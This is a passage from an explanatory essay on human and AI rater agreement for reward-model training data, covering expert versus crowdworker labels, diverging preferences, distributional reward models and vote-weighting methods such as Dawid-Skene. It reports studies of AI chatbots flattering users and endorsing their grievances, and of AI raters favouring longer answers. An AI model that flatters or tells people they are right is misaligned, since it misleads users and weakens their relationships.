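Nakamura and colleagues made a fairer comparison. They drew 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies and wrote yes-or-no coding instructions based on the original articles. The three researchers, all PhD students in political science, labelled the texts without discussing them. They then had 13 AI models follow the same instructions and compared each model with each student.

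On the seven tasks where the students agreed with each other more, their average alpha was 0.61, and every AI model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, scored between 0.47 and 0.64 for agreement with them. On the other seven, the students' average was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. When people's labels are noisy, an AI rater can agree with them more than they agree with each other, as the perfect rater does in the example of the three experts.

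People and AI models also had trouble with the same texts. On the tasks with better agreement, the models matched a given student about 89% of the time when the other two students agreed about a text, and 66% of the time when those two disagreed. Two randomly chosen AI models disagreed on about 7.5% of the texts where the students were unanimous, and on 25% of the texts where they were not.

Some of this trouble came from the instructions. For one task, about an adversary's domestic politics, the researchers rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. The students' alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several AI models reached 0.54 or more. Two small models got worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were too complex for them. When two experts label a preference pair differently, clarifying the guideline may therefore help more than adding a third expert.

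The students knew political science but had no training or practice in these tasks, so their agreement probably understates what a trained team would achieve. When Nakamura and colleagues had specialists label some texts from two of the studies, the students did not systematically disagree with the specialists more than they did with one another.

### Why generalists lag behind

In the political science tasks too, crowdworkers agreed less with the student coders than the AI models did. Nakamura and colleagues recruited 165 crowdworkers, gave them the same instructions, and disabled copying and pasting so that they couldn't easily use a chatbot. The crowdworkers disagreed most on the texts that divided the students or the AI models, so ambiguity affected them too, but they agreed less with the students than the models did on both easy and hard tasks.

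In the empathy ratings, crowdworkers differed from experts partly because they scored more generously. Their average was higher than the experts' on 18 of the 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers gave helpers credit for meaning well, while experts judged the words. Generosity would matter less for preference pairs, since a rater who is equally generous to both responses still picks the same winner.

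But crowdworkers also read some replies in the opposite way from the experts. In 48% of the conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the reply validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. The experts never disagreed with each other in this way. When one helper answered that "we all wish things were different", the experts thought the reply brushed aside the person's own trouble. Only one of four crowdworkers called it dismissive, while the others said it validated emotions, encouraged the person to say more, and showed understanding.

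Even after up to an hour of training with feedback, the crowdworkers who judged whether replies explored someone's feelings had a kappa of only 0.51 with the experts, compared with 0.76 between experts. Only one crowdworker rated each of those conversations, but averaging several crowdworkers' ratings in the other collections did not bring them up to the experts' level either. The crowdworkers may have put in less effort, which neither experiment could separate from lack of skill.

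### Where AI raters fall short

In an earlier experiment, AI raters appeared much closer to ordinary people than to experts. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, recruited ten dietitians, ten clinical psychologists and ten lay users for each field. The participants and GPT-4, a leading model at the time, compared two chatbots' answers to 25 questions per field.

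| Share of overall choices that matched | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Experts with the AI rater | 64% | 60% |
| Experts with the AI rater told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Lay users with the AI rater | 80% | 80% |
| Lay users with the AI rater told to act as an expert | 76% | 76% |

Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by four percentage points and lowered its agreement with the lay users by four. With 25 questions per field, four points equals one question. The percentages are also not corrected for chance agreement. The two chatbots being compared were GPT-4o and the older, weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. If every rater had preferred GPT-4o's answer four times in five, regardless of the question, any two raters would have agreed 68% of the time.

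The written explanations are more informative. A dietitian rejected one answer because it didn't warn that a ketogenic diet can be dangerous for someone with diabetes, and a psychologist rejected another because it suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed such errors and repeated details from the answers. It also tended to treat longer answers as clearer, while the psychologists worried that a long answer could overwhelm an anxious reader. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 resembled lay users because lay users gave most of the feedback used to train it, but they did not test this.

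AI raters newer than GPT-4 still lag behind experts on at least one task, choosing between research ideas. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked ten researchers in the field to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

The researchers' first opinions were almost useless as labels. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers from the other discussion pair agreed only 53% of the time. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgments that a researcher felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would pick the same winner in these pairs 77% of the time.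 The best AI rater, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and the other AI raters were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

If guessing gives 50%, these figures correspond to a kappa of about 0.54 for the researchers and 0.20 for Fable 5. The filtering left only pairs on which one researcher saw a clear winner and the others mostly agreed, so the difference can't be due to vague questions.

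Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, yet both scored near chance on this test. The test has so few pairs that each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which is too large to rank the models reliably.

Each proposal answered a question about AI safety, and Fable 5 was less accurate when both proposals in a pair answered the same one. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but its overall score implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. The AI raters often dwelled on how well a proposal answered its question, even though the scoring guide they saw told them not to. When the researchers removed the question, the AI raters' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points, so some of the shortfall came from a bias that can be corrected.

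A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the human nor the AI raters had a fair chance to think. The humans had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the AI raters wrote little and could not search the web. Extra effort seems to help, at least for Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest.

### What the easier tasks have in common

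AI raters came closest to people on tasks where the evidence was in the text and raters had a written rule for what to look for. Finding a question in a transcript, for example, takes no special knowledge. But the answer that the dietitian rejected left out the dangers of a ketogenic diet, so a rater had to know them already. Choosing a research proposal also requires a guess about whether the idea will work. In the researchers' recorded discussions, 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about this, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases, and another 9% arose because one researcher didn't know about earlier work.

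The skill was also hard to teach to the AI raters in a prompt. Sample judgments from the researchers helped only some of them. The AI raters' written justifications show that they often picked up crude rules from these samples, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

Yet language models with specialised extra training have predicted the findings of neuroscience experiments better than human experts. Predicting which proposal a researcher will prefer is a different task, so an AI rater could predict experimental results better than the researchers and still do badly on the 92 pairs, where the right answer is whichever proposal one confident researcher preferred. About a fifth of the researchers' disagreements were about how to weigh importance, feasibility and novelty, which is partly a matter of preference.

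A developer should have at least two experts label the same sample independently before replacing experts with an AI rater. Without the experts' agreement with each other as a baseline, a kappa of 0.3 between an expert and an AI rater could result from either a bad AI rater or a badly worded question.

### What agreement cannot show

When each pair has one right answer, the rate at which two raters agree sets an upper limit on their average accuracy but guarantees very little, because raters who agree may both be wrong. If they agree on 80% of pairs, exactly one of them is right on each of the remaining 20%. Their average accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 10%, if they are wrong whenever they agree, to 90%, if they are right whenever they agree.

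Correlated errors, meaning mistakes that raters make on the same items, raise agreement without making anyone more accurate. Two raters who are each right 70% of the time agree on 58% of response pairs if their mistakes are independent and on all of them if their mistakes are identical. In the 2024 experiment, lay users agreed with GPT-4 more often than dietitians agreed with one another. This doesn't show that lay users were better raters, because they and GPT-4 may have favored the same kind of answer.

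Raters can also agree by following a rule instead of using judgment. Two raters who always choose the longer response will have a kappa of 1. Nakamura and colleagues give a subtler example, a rule to mark every unclear text "no". This would probably raise agreement but misrepresent the texts that could reasonably be read either way.

Even agreement among experts shows only that they apply the same standard. In one of the four collections used by Kumar and colleagues, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies they received. On six of the nine questions, crowdworkers agreed with these support-seekers more than the experts did (median kappa 0.33 versus 0.11). Kumar and colleagues suspect this is only because crowdworkers and support-seekers both tend to rate generously, which is plausible because weighted kappa rises when two groups are equally generous. If that suspicion is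 wrong, the experts and the AI rater had agreed on a standard that the support-seekers did not share.

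## When disagreement is a difference of preference and not an error

Two raters who judge a response by different standards can disagree without either being wrong. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two kinds of prompt. A rater who prefers "London" to "Paris" when the prompt asks for the capital of France has made a mistake, but one who prefers "Summer" to "Fall" when it asks for the best season of the year is only expressing a preference.

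Some prompts have two reasonable readings. HelpSteer2, a public dataset of rated chatbot responses, contains the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One response described itself as a robust and scalable server. The other displayed the program's command prompt and waited for an instruction. The better response depends on what the user wanted.

Giving competent raters more weight makes sense for a factual question, such as what the capital of France is. Suppose 100 raters, each right 70% of the time and erring independently, split 60 to 40 between two answers. If one answer is correct, the odds that the majority chose it are $(0.7/0.3)^{20}$, or about 23 million to one, so a developer can treat the label as certain. If the raters split the same way on whether summer or fall is better, the same calculation makes it nearly certain that summer is better,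 although 40 of them prefer fall. If the developer also estimates competence from how often each rater agrees with the others, raters who prefer fall will look unreliable, and their answers will count for less on questions about capitals too.

A database engineer may be the most competent rater available for the PostgreSQL prompt and still know no better than other raters whether the user wanted a description or a game. Tripling the weight of the engineer's ratings would teach the chatbot to assume the engineer's interpretation, when it might do better to ask the user what they meant.

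### How often preferences diverge

A diverging preference is a disagreement in which each rater's choice is reasonable given what that rater wants. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for these disagreements in MultiPref, where four people compared each pair of responses, and HelpSteer2, where three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5. They counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different responses, unless every preference was slight or a tie. Preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Some raters strongly preferred one response and others the opposite one in 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

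The count includes plain mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues also read samples of the contested pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one pair can have several causes.

| What raters disagreed about | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the prompt | The PostgreSQL server | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
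| Format | A numbered list or headings to compare two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Two accounts of Schrödinger's cat, one assuming more physics | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to suggest ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
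| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| How to refuse | Two ways of rejecting a loaded question about an ethnic group | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | An answer that recommends the wrong algorithm | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt influenced over 75% of the disagreements. The individual percentages are rough, since three of the researchers reached a kappa of just under 0.6 when they labelled the same 50 pairs from each dataset.

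Something can also influence a rater's choice without justifying it. Someone who chose the 356-word answer about necklaces may have wanted the detail or taken the length as a sign of effort. The taxonomy identifies what raters differed on, but not whether they would stand by their choices. Still, most of these pairs don't seem to have a right answer that a better-qualified rater would have found.

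### How standard reward models treat a split

If raters split evenly on a pair, a reward model trained on their votes should learn to score the two responses equally. But in practice it also has to identify contested pairs among prompts it has never seen, and Zhang and colleagues found that standard models don't. One of their models, trained on aggregated labels, predicted scores on the five-point scale. On average, it scored the two responses 1.57 points apart when raters agreed and 1.34 points apart when they strongly preferred opposite responses. Training on every rater's label instead of the majority label didn't solve the problem. A chatbot trained on such scores is rewarded nearly as much for taking one side of a contested question as for giving the right answer to a settled one.

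Padmakumar and colleagues found a related weakness in an older reward model. They asked three people to estimate how many users out of ten would prefer each response. The model's predictions correlated 0.80 with these estimates on prompts with one correct answer, but only 0.57 on prompts with several.

Adding AI raters doesn't resolve differences of preference. The AI rater that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner about as often when people disagreed (73.8% of MultiPref's contested pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). When people were divided over whether a chatbot should comply with a request or refuse it, the AI rater chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18% of the time. Adding its labels to a divided human pool would tip the result towards compliance.

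Part of the difficulty is that the Bradley-Terry model represents both indifference and disagreement with a single margin between scores. It gives neither response a lead when raters can't choose between two near-identical responses, or when half the raters love one response and half love the other. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) put it in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, the model can express disagreement only by shrinking the margin.

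### Distributional reward models

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each response. In the version that Zhang and colleagues propose, each response has a mean score $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures how much raters differ about it. A rater's preference between A and B depends on the difference between two draws:

$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

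The correlation $\rho$ accounts for raters' tendency to judge similar responses alike. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything larger as a strong preference for A. Negative differences count as preferences for B, with the same cut-offs. Training then adjusts the means and spreads until the predicted mix of ties, slight preferences and strong preferences resembles the raters' mix.

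When two responses have equal mean rewards, Bradley-Terry predicts an even split whether raters are indifferent or divided. Modeling the standard deviation of the reward difference separates these cases. If it is 0.3, the model predicts that about 90% of raters will call a tie. If it is 2, only about 20% will, while 23% will strongly prefer one response and 23% the other.

Zhang and colleagues used AUROC to test whether the models could recognise strongly contested pairs. Here, AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels scored 0.458 and the new model scored 0.615. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicts what share of raters will give each score from 1 to 5 raised the AUROC from 0.489 to 0.648.

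About a quarter of the gain on MultiPref only brings the model up to chance level, and at 0.615 it still gets 38 of every 100 such comparisons wrong. That is accurate enough to help find pairs worth reviewing, but not to discard them automatically. The model was no worse than Bradley-Terry at its main task, picking the response that raters preferred 66.4% of the time, compared with 66.3% for Bradley-Terry.

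The strength of each preference matters for this method because votes for "A" or "B" alone can't show how large the standard deviations are. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation would leave all the predicted votes unchanged. Zhang and colleagues set the scale with fixed cut-offs for slight and strong preferences. Fang and colleagues set it with two yes-or-no labels on each response, which they call anchors, for whether the response is better than poor and whether it is good.

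If the two thresholds are at −1 and 1, and 84% of judgments place a response above the lower one and 16% above the upper one, the response's mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. After training on MultiPref, a small model with anchors scored between 78.4% and 82.1% on RewardBench, compared with 73.2% for one that predicted means and spreads without anchors and 71.7% for Bradley-Terry. But the anchors came from other AI models, with one score per response, so they held no direct information about how people differ. Some of the improvement may come from the extra guidance of those models.

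### When users like what professionals would reject

Some apparent differences of taste between users and professionals are closer to the Paris question. *When Support Escalates Distress* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied AI replies to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. The AI model endorsed the poster's view of what had happened and who was to blame more often when told to act as a friend than when told to act as a therapist. As a therapist, it more often suggested another way of seeing things. Chi and colleagues worry that endorsement can reinforce distress, as when friends keep going over the same grievance.

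They then asked 94 American adults to rate replies of each kind, without revealing that an AI had written them. The friend's replies scored 2.87 for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4 and the therapist's 2.78, so the raters had no clear preference for the riskier replies. The raters often failed to notice the risk, and a majority of them detected endorsement in 18 of the 30 instances where two clinically trained raters had both found it. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) likewise found that lay ratings did not differ significantly between answers that experts considered perfect and other answers.

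The trained raters agreed less about endorsement (a kappa of 0.40) than about soothing (0.80). Endorsement can be the right response to someone who really was mistreated, and Chi and colleagues didn't measure how anyone felt afterwards.

Flattery is a clearer case of users liking something that may be bad for them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either tended to take their side or didn't. People rated the flattering chatbot's responses 9% higher in quality and trusted it more, but were 10% less willing to repair the relationship afterwards.

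When users disagree with a professional, a developer could show them what the professional noticed and let them choose again. Users who change their minds had lacked information. If users keep their original choice, they have a preference that the professional doesn't share, and the developer has to decide whose judgment the reward model should learn.

### Following the expert

Professionals can recognise harm that users miss, which is a good reason to let them overrule users. For example, if a psychiatrist sees that a reply reinforces a delusion, that judgement should outweigh the ratings of three people who found the reply kind.

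Psychiatrists might disagree with one another about the same response. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the questions, measured by the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from the responses and not from the raters or chance. They differed most over suicide and self-harm. In interviews, they described different approaches to their work, which prioritized safety, keeping the person engaged, or cultural context.

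Averaging ratings can hide a difference of preference. Suppose a psychiatrist who puts safety first gives a 5 to a reply that refers the person to a crisis line and a 1 to a reply that keeps the conversation going. A colleague gives the opposite ratings. Both replies then average 3, the same as a vague reply that both raters give a 3.

Experts can also disagree with themselves. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked experts to score business proposals again after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, though the rest moved by just one point. The published shares are all multiples of one eighth, so the sample may have been very small. Written standards didn't capture the experts' judgment well. The researchers had a language model imitate each expert, and when they also gave it the expert's stated criteria, its accuracy fell for seven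 of the nine experts. In *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (2026), experts choosing between therapy-style responses agreed about as often as they would by chance.

Experts who disagree about how to talk to a suicidal person may still all recognise a dangerous drug dose, so a developer could follow experts only where they agree. This rule is sound for drug doses, but it gives no answer for many of the messages about suicide, where a developer would most want one.

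### Following the user

The opposite policy is to trust users, since they know what they want from a chatbot and can reasonably resent a professional deciding for them. Someone who asks for a short answer, knowing it will omit details, hasn't made an error for an expert to correct.

The experiment on flattery is hard to reconcile with this policy, because developers who train on what users like will get chatbots that tell people they are right. The problem may be the timing of the ratings, which people gave straight after the conversation. A user who looks back a month later, with the friendship still broken, might rate the same advice differently. Cheng and colleagues didn't test this, but a developer could ask for delayed ratings. Even then, the friend on the other side of the quarrel wouldn't get to rate the advice, so users' ratings can't be the only safeguard when a response affects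 other people.

### Keeping the whole distribution

A developer can also decline to pick a winner. Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose training several reward models whose votes split the way people's do. If $\alpha_j$ is the weight of reward model $j$ and a share $p$ of raters prefer A to B, the aim is

$$\sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}[r_j(A) > r_j(B)] = p$$

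A developer can represent differences in preference with a set of reward models, each given a weight. If 60% of people prefer summer, reward models with 60% of the total weight should prefer it too. Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set can come close to matching these proportions, however many raters there are. The developer trains a separate chatbot on each reward model. A user can then see answers from several chatbots, choose one that suits them, or get a response from one drawn at random according to the weights.

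The reward models may not correspond to real groups of people. If 60% of raters prefer summer and 60% prefer short answers, the totals don't show whether the same raters prefer both.

A faithful copy of what people prefer would include their cruelty and their mistakes. *Position* (2026), which accepts much of the case for pluralism, argues for a non-negotiable floor that would rule out "a vast array of actual human preferences". Halpern and colleagues offer a partial answer by showing that a developer can remove reward models that disagree with the population unusually often and still match the overall split fairly well. But this method removes views for being unusual, so it might discard a harmless minority taste and would keep a popular error, such as the belief that a fluent answer about the Electoral College must be right. A developer would need some other basis for the floor, but could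 apply it first and then preserve the distribution of the preferences that pass.

The cost of hiring several raters per response to estimate a split is a lesser problem. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict a whole population's answers to questions about social attitudes from a few people's ratings. With five-point ratings, the model needed about 44% fewer raters than a simple average did, but it barely helped with yes-or-no ratings.

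### Splitting the rating into separate questions

Many of these conflicts arise because "Which response is better?" combines several questions. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) instead gave each group of raters the questions it was better placed to answer. Five physicians and ten lay people rated the same AI answers to 30 medical questions from Reddit. The physicians judged qualities such as accuracy, urgency and possible harm, while the lay people judged whether the answers were easy to understand, trustworthy and possible to act on.

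Asking separate questions about preference and specific criteria helps even when one person answers them all. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,168 comparisons in which clinicians chose the better of two AI responses and also scored both on several criteria. In 46% of the comparisons, the clinician scored the preferred response no safer than the other. Most of these were ties, and the preferred response was less safe in only 4%. The clinicians therefore seldom chose against their own safety judgment, but a reward model trained on their choices alone couldn't distinguish the choices that had to do with safety from those that didn't.

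The chatbot's training usually needs a single score, so somebody must combine the experts' and users' ratings, and their disagreement becomes one about how much weight each rating should get. Suppose response A beats B by 0.3 on the experts' accuracy scale and loses by 0.4 on the users' clarity scale. A wins overall if accuracy gets more than 57% of the weight and loses otherwise.

That is still an improvement, because the developer must now choose the weight openly instead of inheriting it from whichever raters were in the pool. Some questions don't need a weight, because the developer can reject any response that experts agree is dangerous, however clearly it is written, and let users' ratings decide among the rest.

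Raters may not answer the questions independently, even when the form separates them. In Elhassan and colleagues' data, accuracy and harmlessness explained 0.55 of the variation in clinicians' preferences, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, and length, clarity and completeness explained 0.59. All five, plus two minor features, explained only 0.73, so the two sets of ratings overlapped heavily. Clinicians may have rated answers as clearer because they had already judged them accurate, or the accurate answers may have been clearer. Asking different people each question would keep one judgment from influencing the other, as long as each group can answer its own question. For example, the lay raters who missed 12 of the 30 instances of endorsement could still say whether a reply was easy to follow.

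## Weighting ratings when the right answer is unknown

Many disagreements between raters have a right answer, such as whether a drug dose is dangerous or how many electors are in the US Electoral College. The developer usually doesn't know the right answer when the labels arrive, but can often infer it from how each rater voted and how reliable each rater is. The methods for doing this are meant for questions of fact, not matters of taste.

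### The log-odds rule

Suppose three generalists prefer response A, while an expert and an AI rater prefer response B. Each generalist is right 65% of the time, the expert 85% and the AI rater 80%, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote picks A.

If A is better, the three generalists are right and the other two raters are wrong. The chance of that combination is $0.65^3 \times 0.15 \times 0.20$, or 0.8%. If B is better, the chance of the same five votes is $0.35^3 \times 0.85 \times 0.80$, or 2.9%. The votes are about 3.5 times as likely if B is better, so a developer who had no reason to favour either response beforehand should now give B a 78% chance of being better.

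Each vote multiplies the odds of the response it favours by $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the rater's accuracy. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a weighted vote:

$$\ln \frac{P(A \text{ is better})}{P(B \text{ is better})} = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if rater $i$ votes for A and −1 if the vote is for B.

| Rater | Accuracy | Weight | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
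| Each of three generalists | 65% | 0.62 | A |
| Expert | 85% | 1.73 | B |
| AI rater | 80% | 1.39 | B |

The weights for B add up to 1.26 more than those for A, which gives B a 78% chance of being right. Without the AI rater, A would lead by 0.12 and have about a 53% chance, because this expert doesn't quite outweigh the three generalists. An expert would have to be right more than 86.5% of the time to outweigh them.

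A rater who guesses at random has a weight of zero. One who is right 99% of the time has a weight of 4.6, more than the combined weight of seven of these generalists. A rater who is wrong more often than right has a negative weight, so their vote counts as evidence for the other response.

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) credits the rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that no other way of combining the votes is right more often. Their proof assumes that each rater's accuracy is known, that raters make mistakes independently, and that both answers are equally likely to be right before any votes are seen. Showing the two responses in random order satisfies the last condition.

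With these five raters, the rule would be right on 88.8% of pairs, compared with 86.7% for a majority vote and 85% for the expert alone. In practice, the rule means following the expert and the AI rater when they agree and letting the generalists decide when they don't.

The developer can train the reward model using 78% as the share of belief in the loss for split labels. The loss is then lowest when B leads by 1.26, which equals the difference in weights. That lead reflects how sure the developer is that B is better, not how much better it is. If many reliable raters noticed a trivial advantage, B would still get a large lead.

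### Estimating accuracy from the votes themselves

The rule needs each rater's accuracy, and measuring accuracy seems to need the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way round this for patient records, where the true value of an entry may never become available. If raters err independently, the reliable ones will tend to agree with each other, so the pattern of agreement contains information about who is reliable. In its simplest form, with one accuracy per rater, the algorithm goes as follows:

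1. Give each pair the label that most raters chose.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy as the share of pairs on which the rater matches these labels.
3. Turn the accuracies into log-odds weights and calculate the probability that A is better in each pair.
4. Re-estimate the accuracies from these probabilities, then the probabilities from the new accuracies, and continue until the numbers settle.

In step 4, a vote for A no longer counts as simply right or wrong. If $q_j$ is the current probability that A is better in pair $j$, a vote for A earns $q_j$ of a point and a vote for B earns $1-q_j$. The rater's new accuracy is the average over all $m$ pairs:

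$$p_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big[v_{ij}\,q_j + (1-v_{ij})(1-q_j)\big]$$

with $v_{ij}$ equal to 1 for a vote for A and 0 for a vote for B.

The table shows one round for three generalists (G1 to G3), an expert and an AI rater on six pairs.

| Pair | G1 | G2 | G3 | Expert | AI | Majority | Chance that A is better after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | A | A | A | A | 93% |
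| 2 | A | B | B | B | B | B | 2% |
| 3 | A | B | A | A | A | A | 98% |
| 4 | B | B | A | B | B | B | 2% |
| 5 | A | A | B | A | A | A | 98% |
| 6 | A | A | A | B | B | A | 24% |

Each generalist matches the majority on four of the six pairs, which gives them an estimated accuracy of 67% and a weight of 0.69. The expert and the AI rater each match it on five, which gives them an estimated accuracy of 83% and a weight of 1.61. On pair 6, their combined weight of 3.22 now exceeds the three generalists' 2.08, so the label changes from A to B.

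In a second round, the generalists lose credit for pair 6 because B is now probably the right answer, while the expert and the AI rater gain credit. The estimates become 93% for the expert and the AI rater and between 53% and 55% for the generalists. The probability that B is right on pair 6 rises from 76% to 99%.

If the rounds continue, the estimated accuracies of the expert and the AI rater approach 100% and those of the generalists approach 50%, so the generalists' votes would end up with no weight. Six pairs are too few to justify such confidence, since the expert and the AI rater just happened to agree on all of them. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) keeps every estimate a fixed distance from 0 and 1, because an estimate that reaches either value can never change.

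### Different errors for different answers

Dawid and Skene's full model gives each rater a table of error rates, with one row for each possible true answer. This adds little for preference pairs shown in random order, since a response's position is unrelated to its quality. The table is more useful when raters label single responses. Suppose a cautious doctor flags 95% of dangerous answers but also 30% of safe ones. A flag from this doctor multiplies the odds of danger by only about 3 and a verdict of "safe" divides them by 14, but a single accuracy figure would give both verdicts the same weight.

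*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared three ways of combining votes from simulated raters. With three votes per item from a pool of five experts and seven mediocre raters, Dawid-Skene was right 88.7% of the time, while majority voting and a reliability-weighted vote were both right 85.4% of the time. When errors depended on the true answer and the pool also included two raters who were usually wrong, Dawid-Skene was right 88.1% of the time and the other two methods 79.4%. The weighted vote did no better than majority voting in either case. With three votes, weights change the outcome only if one rater outweighs the other two combined.

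Estimating the extra detail takes more data. On a five-point scale, each rater's table has 20 error rates to estimate, and Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* that the number of labels required grows with the square of the number of categories. Ahn (2026) measured the effect with AI raters in *AGORA*. He drew 100 random panels of five from ten language models, combined their scores in several ways, and correlated the results with human ratings of news summaries, chat replies and translations. His method, AGORA, uses the order of the scale (a 4 is closer to a 5 than to a 1), so it needs only five numbers per rater on a five-point scale.

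| Items rated | Plain average | Dawid-Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 50 items | 0.518 | 0.514 | 0.545 |
| Summaries, all 1,600 | 0.543 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| Chat replies, 50 items | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.728 |
| Chat replies, all 360 | 0.703 | 0.717 | 0.729 |
| Translations, 50 items | 0.441 | 0.420 | 0.450 |
| Translations, all 19,725 | 0.434 | 0.438 | 0.439 |

On all three tasks, Dawid-Skene was worse than a plain average with 50 items and better, by at most 0.02, with all the items. Ahn shows that such gains vary so much because a plain average loses more by ignoring differences in raters' reliability when those differences are larger. If raters differ twice as much, AGORA needs only about a quarter as many items to outperform a plain average. Weighting should therefore help more in a mixed pool of crowdworkers, specialists and AI models than among five similar language models.

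A cruder method, discarding the rater who agreed least with the others and averaging the rest, did almost as well as AGORA. It scored 0.538 on the 50 summaries and slightly beat AGORA on the 50 translations. Discarding that rater probably removes the weakest member of a panel of AI models, but it may well remove the doctor from a panel of four generalists and one doctor.

### When most raters share a mistake

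Dawid-Skene has the same weakness. Suppose three generalists and two experts label 100 pairs. On 60 of them, everyone chooses the better response. On the other 40, all three generalists choose a response that is fluent but wrong, and both experts reject it. The experts are therefore right on all 100 pairs and the generalists on 60.

The algorithm starts from majority labels, so it estimates the generalists' accuracy at 100% and the experts' at 60%. Even with the generalists capped at 99%, their combined weight on a disputed pair is 13.8, compared with 0.8 for the two experts. The labels therefore don't change, and the algorithm stops after one round with the experts rated barely better than chance. Using a hundred thousand pairs of the same kind would give the same result.

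The error comes from assuming that raters make mistakes independently. Under that assumption, two raters are very unlikely to make the same 40 mistakes, and three are slightly less likely to, so the votes are better explained by the smaller group being wrong. In fact, neither group agreed by coincidence, because the generalists were all responding to the same fluency and the experts to the same facts.

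The votes alone can't reveal the problem. Gao and Zhou point out that if every inferred label were reversed and every accuracy $p$ became $1-p$, the model would fit the votes exactly as well. Choosing between the two solutions requires something beyond the votes, usually the assumption that the average rater does better than chance. That assumption is false on the 40 disputed pairs, where only two of the five votes are right.

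Weighting ratings reliably requires modeling how the raters' errors are correlated, as well as knowing each rater's accuracy. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) constructs a case with three raters in which a rule that assumes independence gives the wrong label a probability close to 1, even though it uses the correct accuracy for every rater.

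### Gold questions

A gold question is an item whose answer the developer already knows, mixed in with the ordinary items so that raters can't tell which is which. Suppose 20 of the 100 pairs are gold, and eight of these have a fluent but wrong response. The generalists score 12 out of 20 and the experts score 20.

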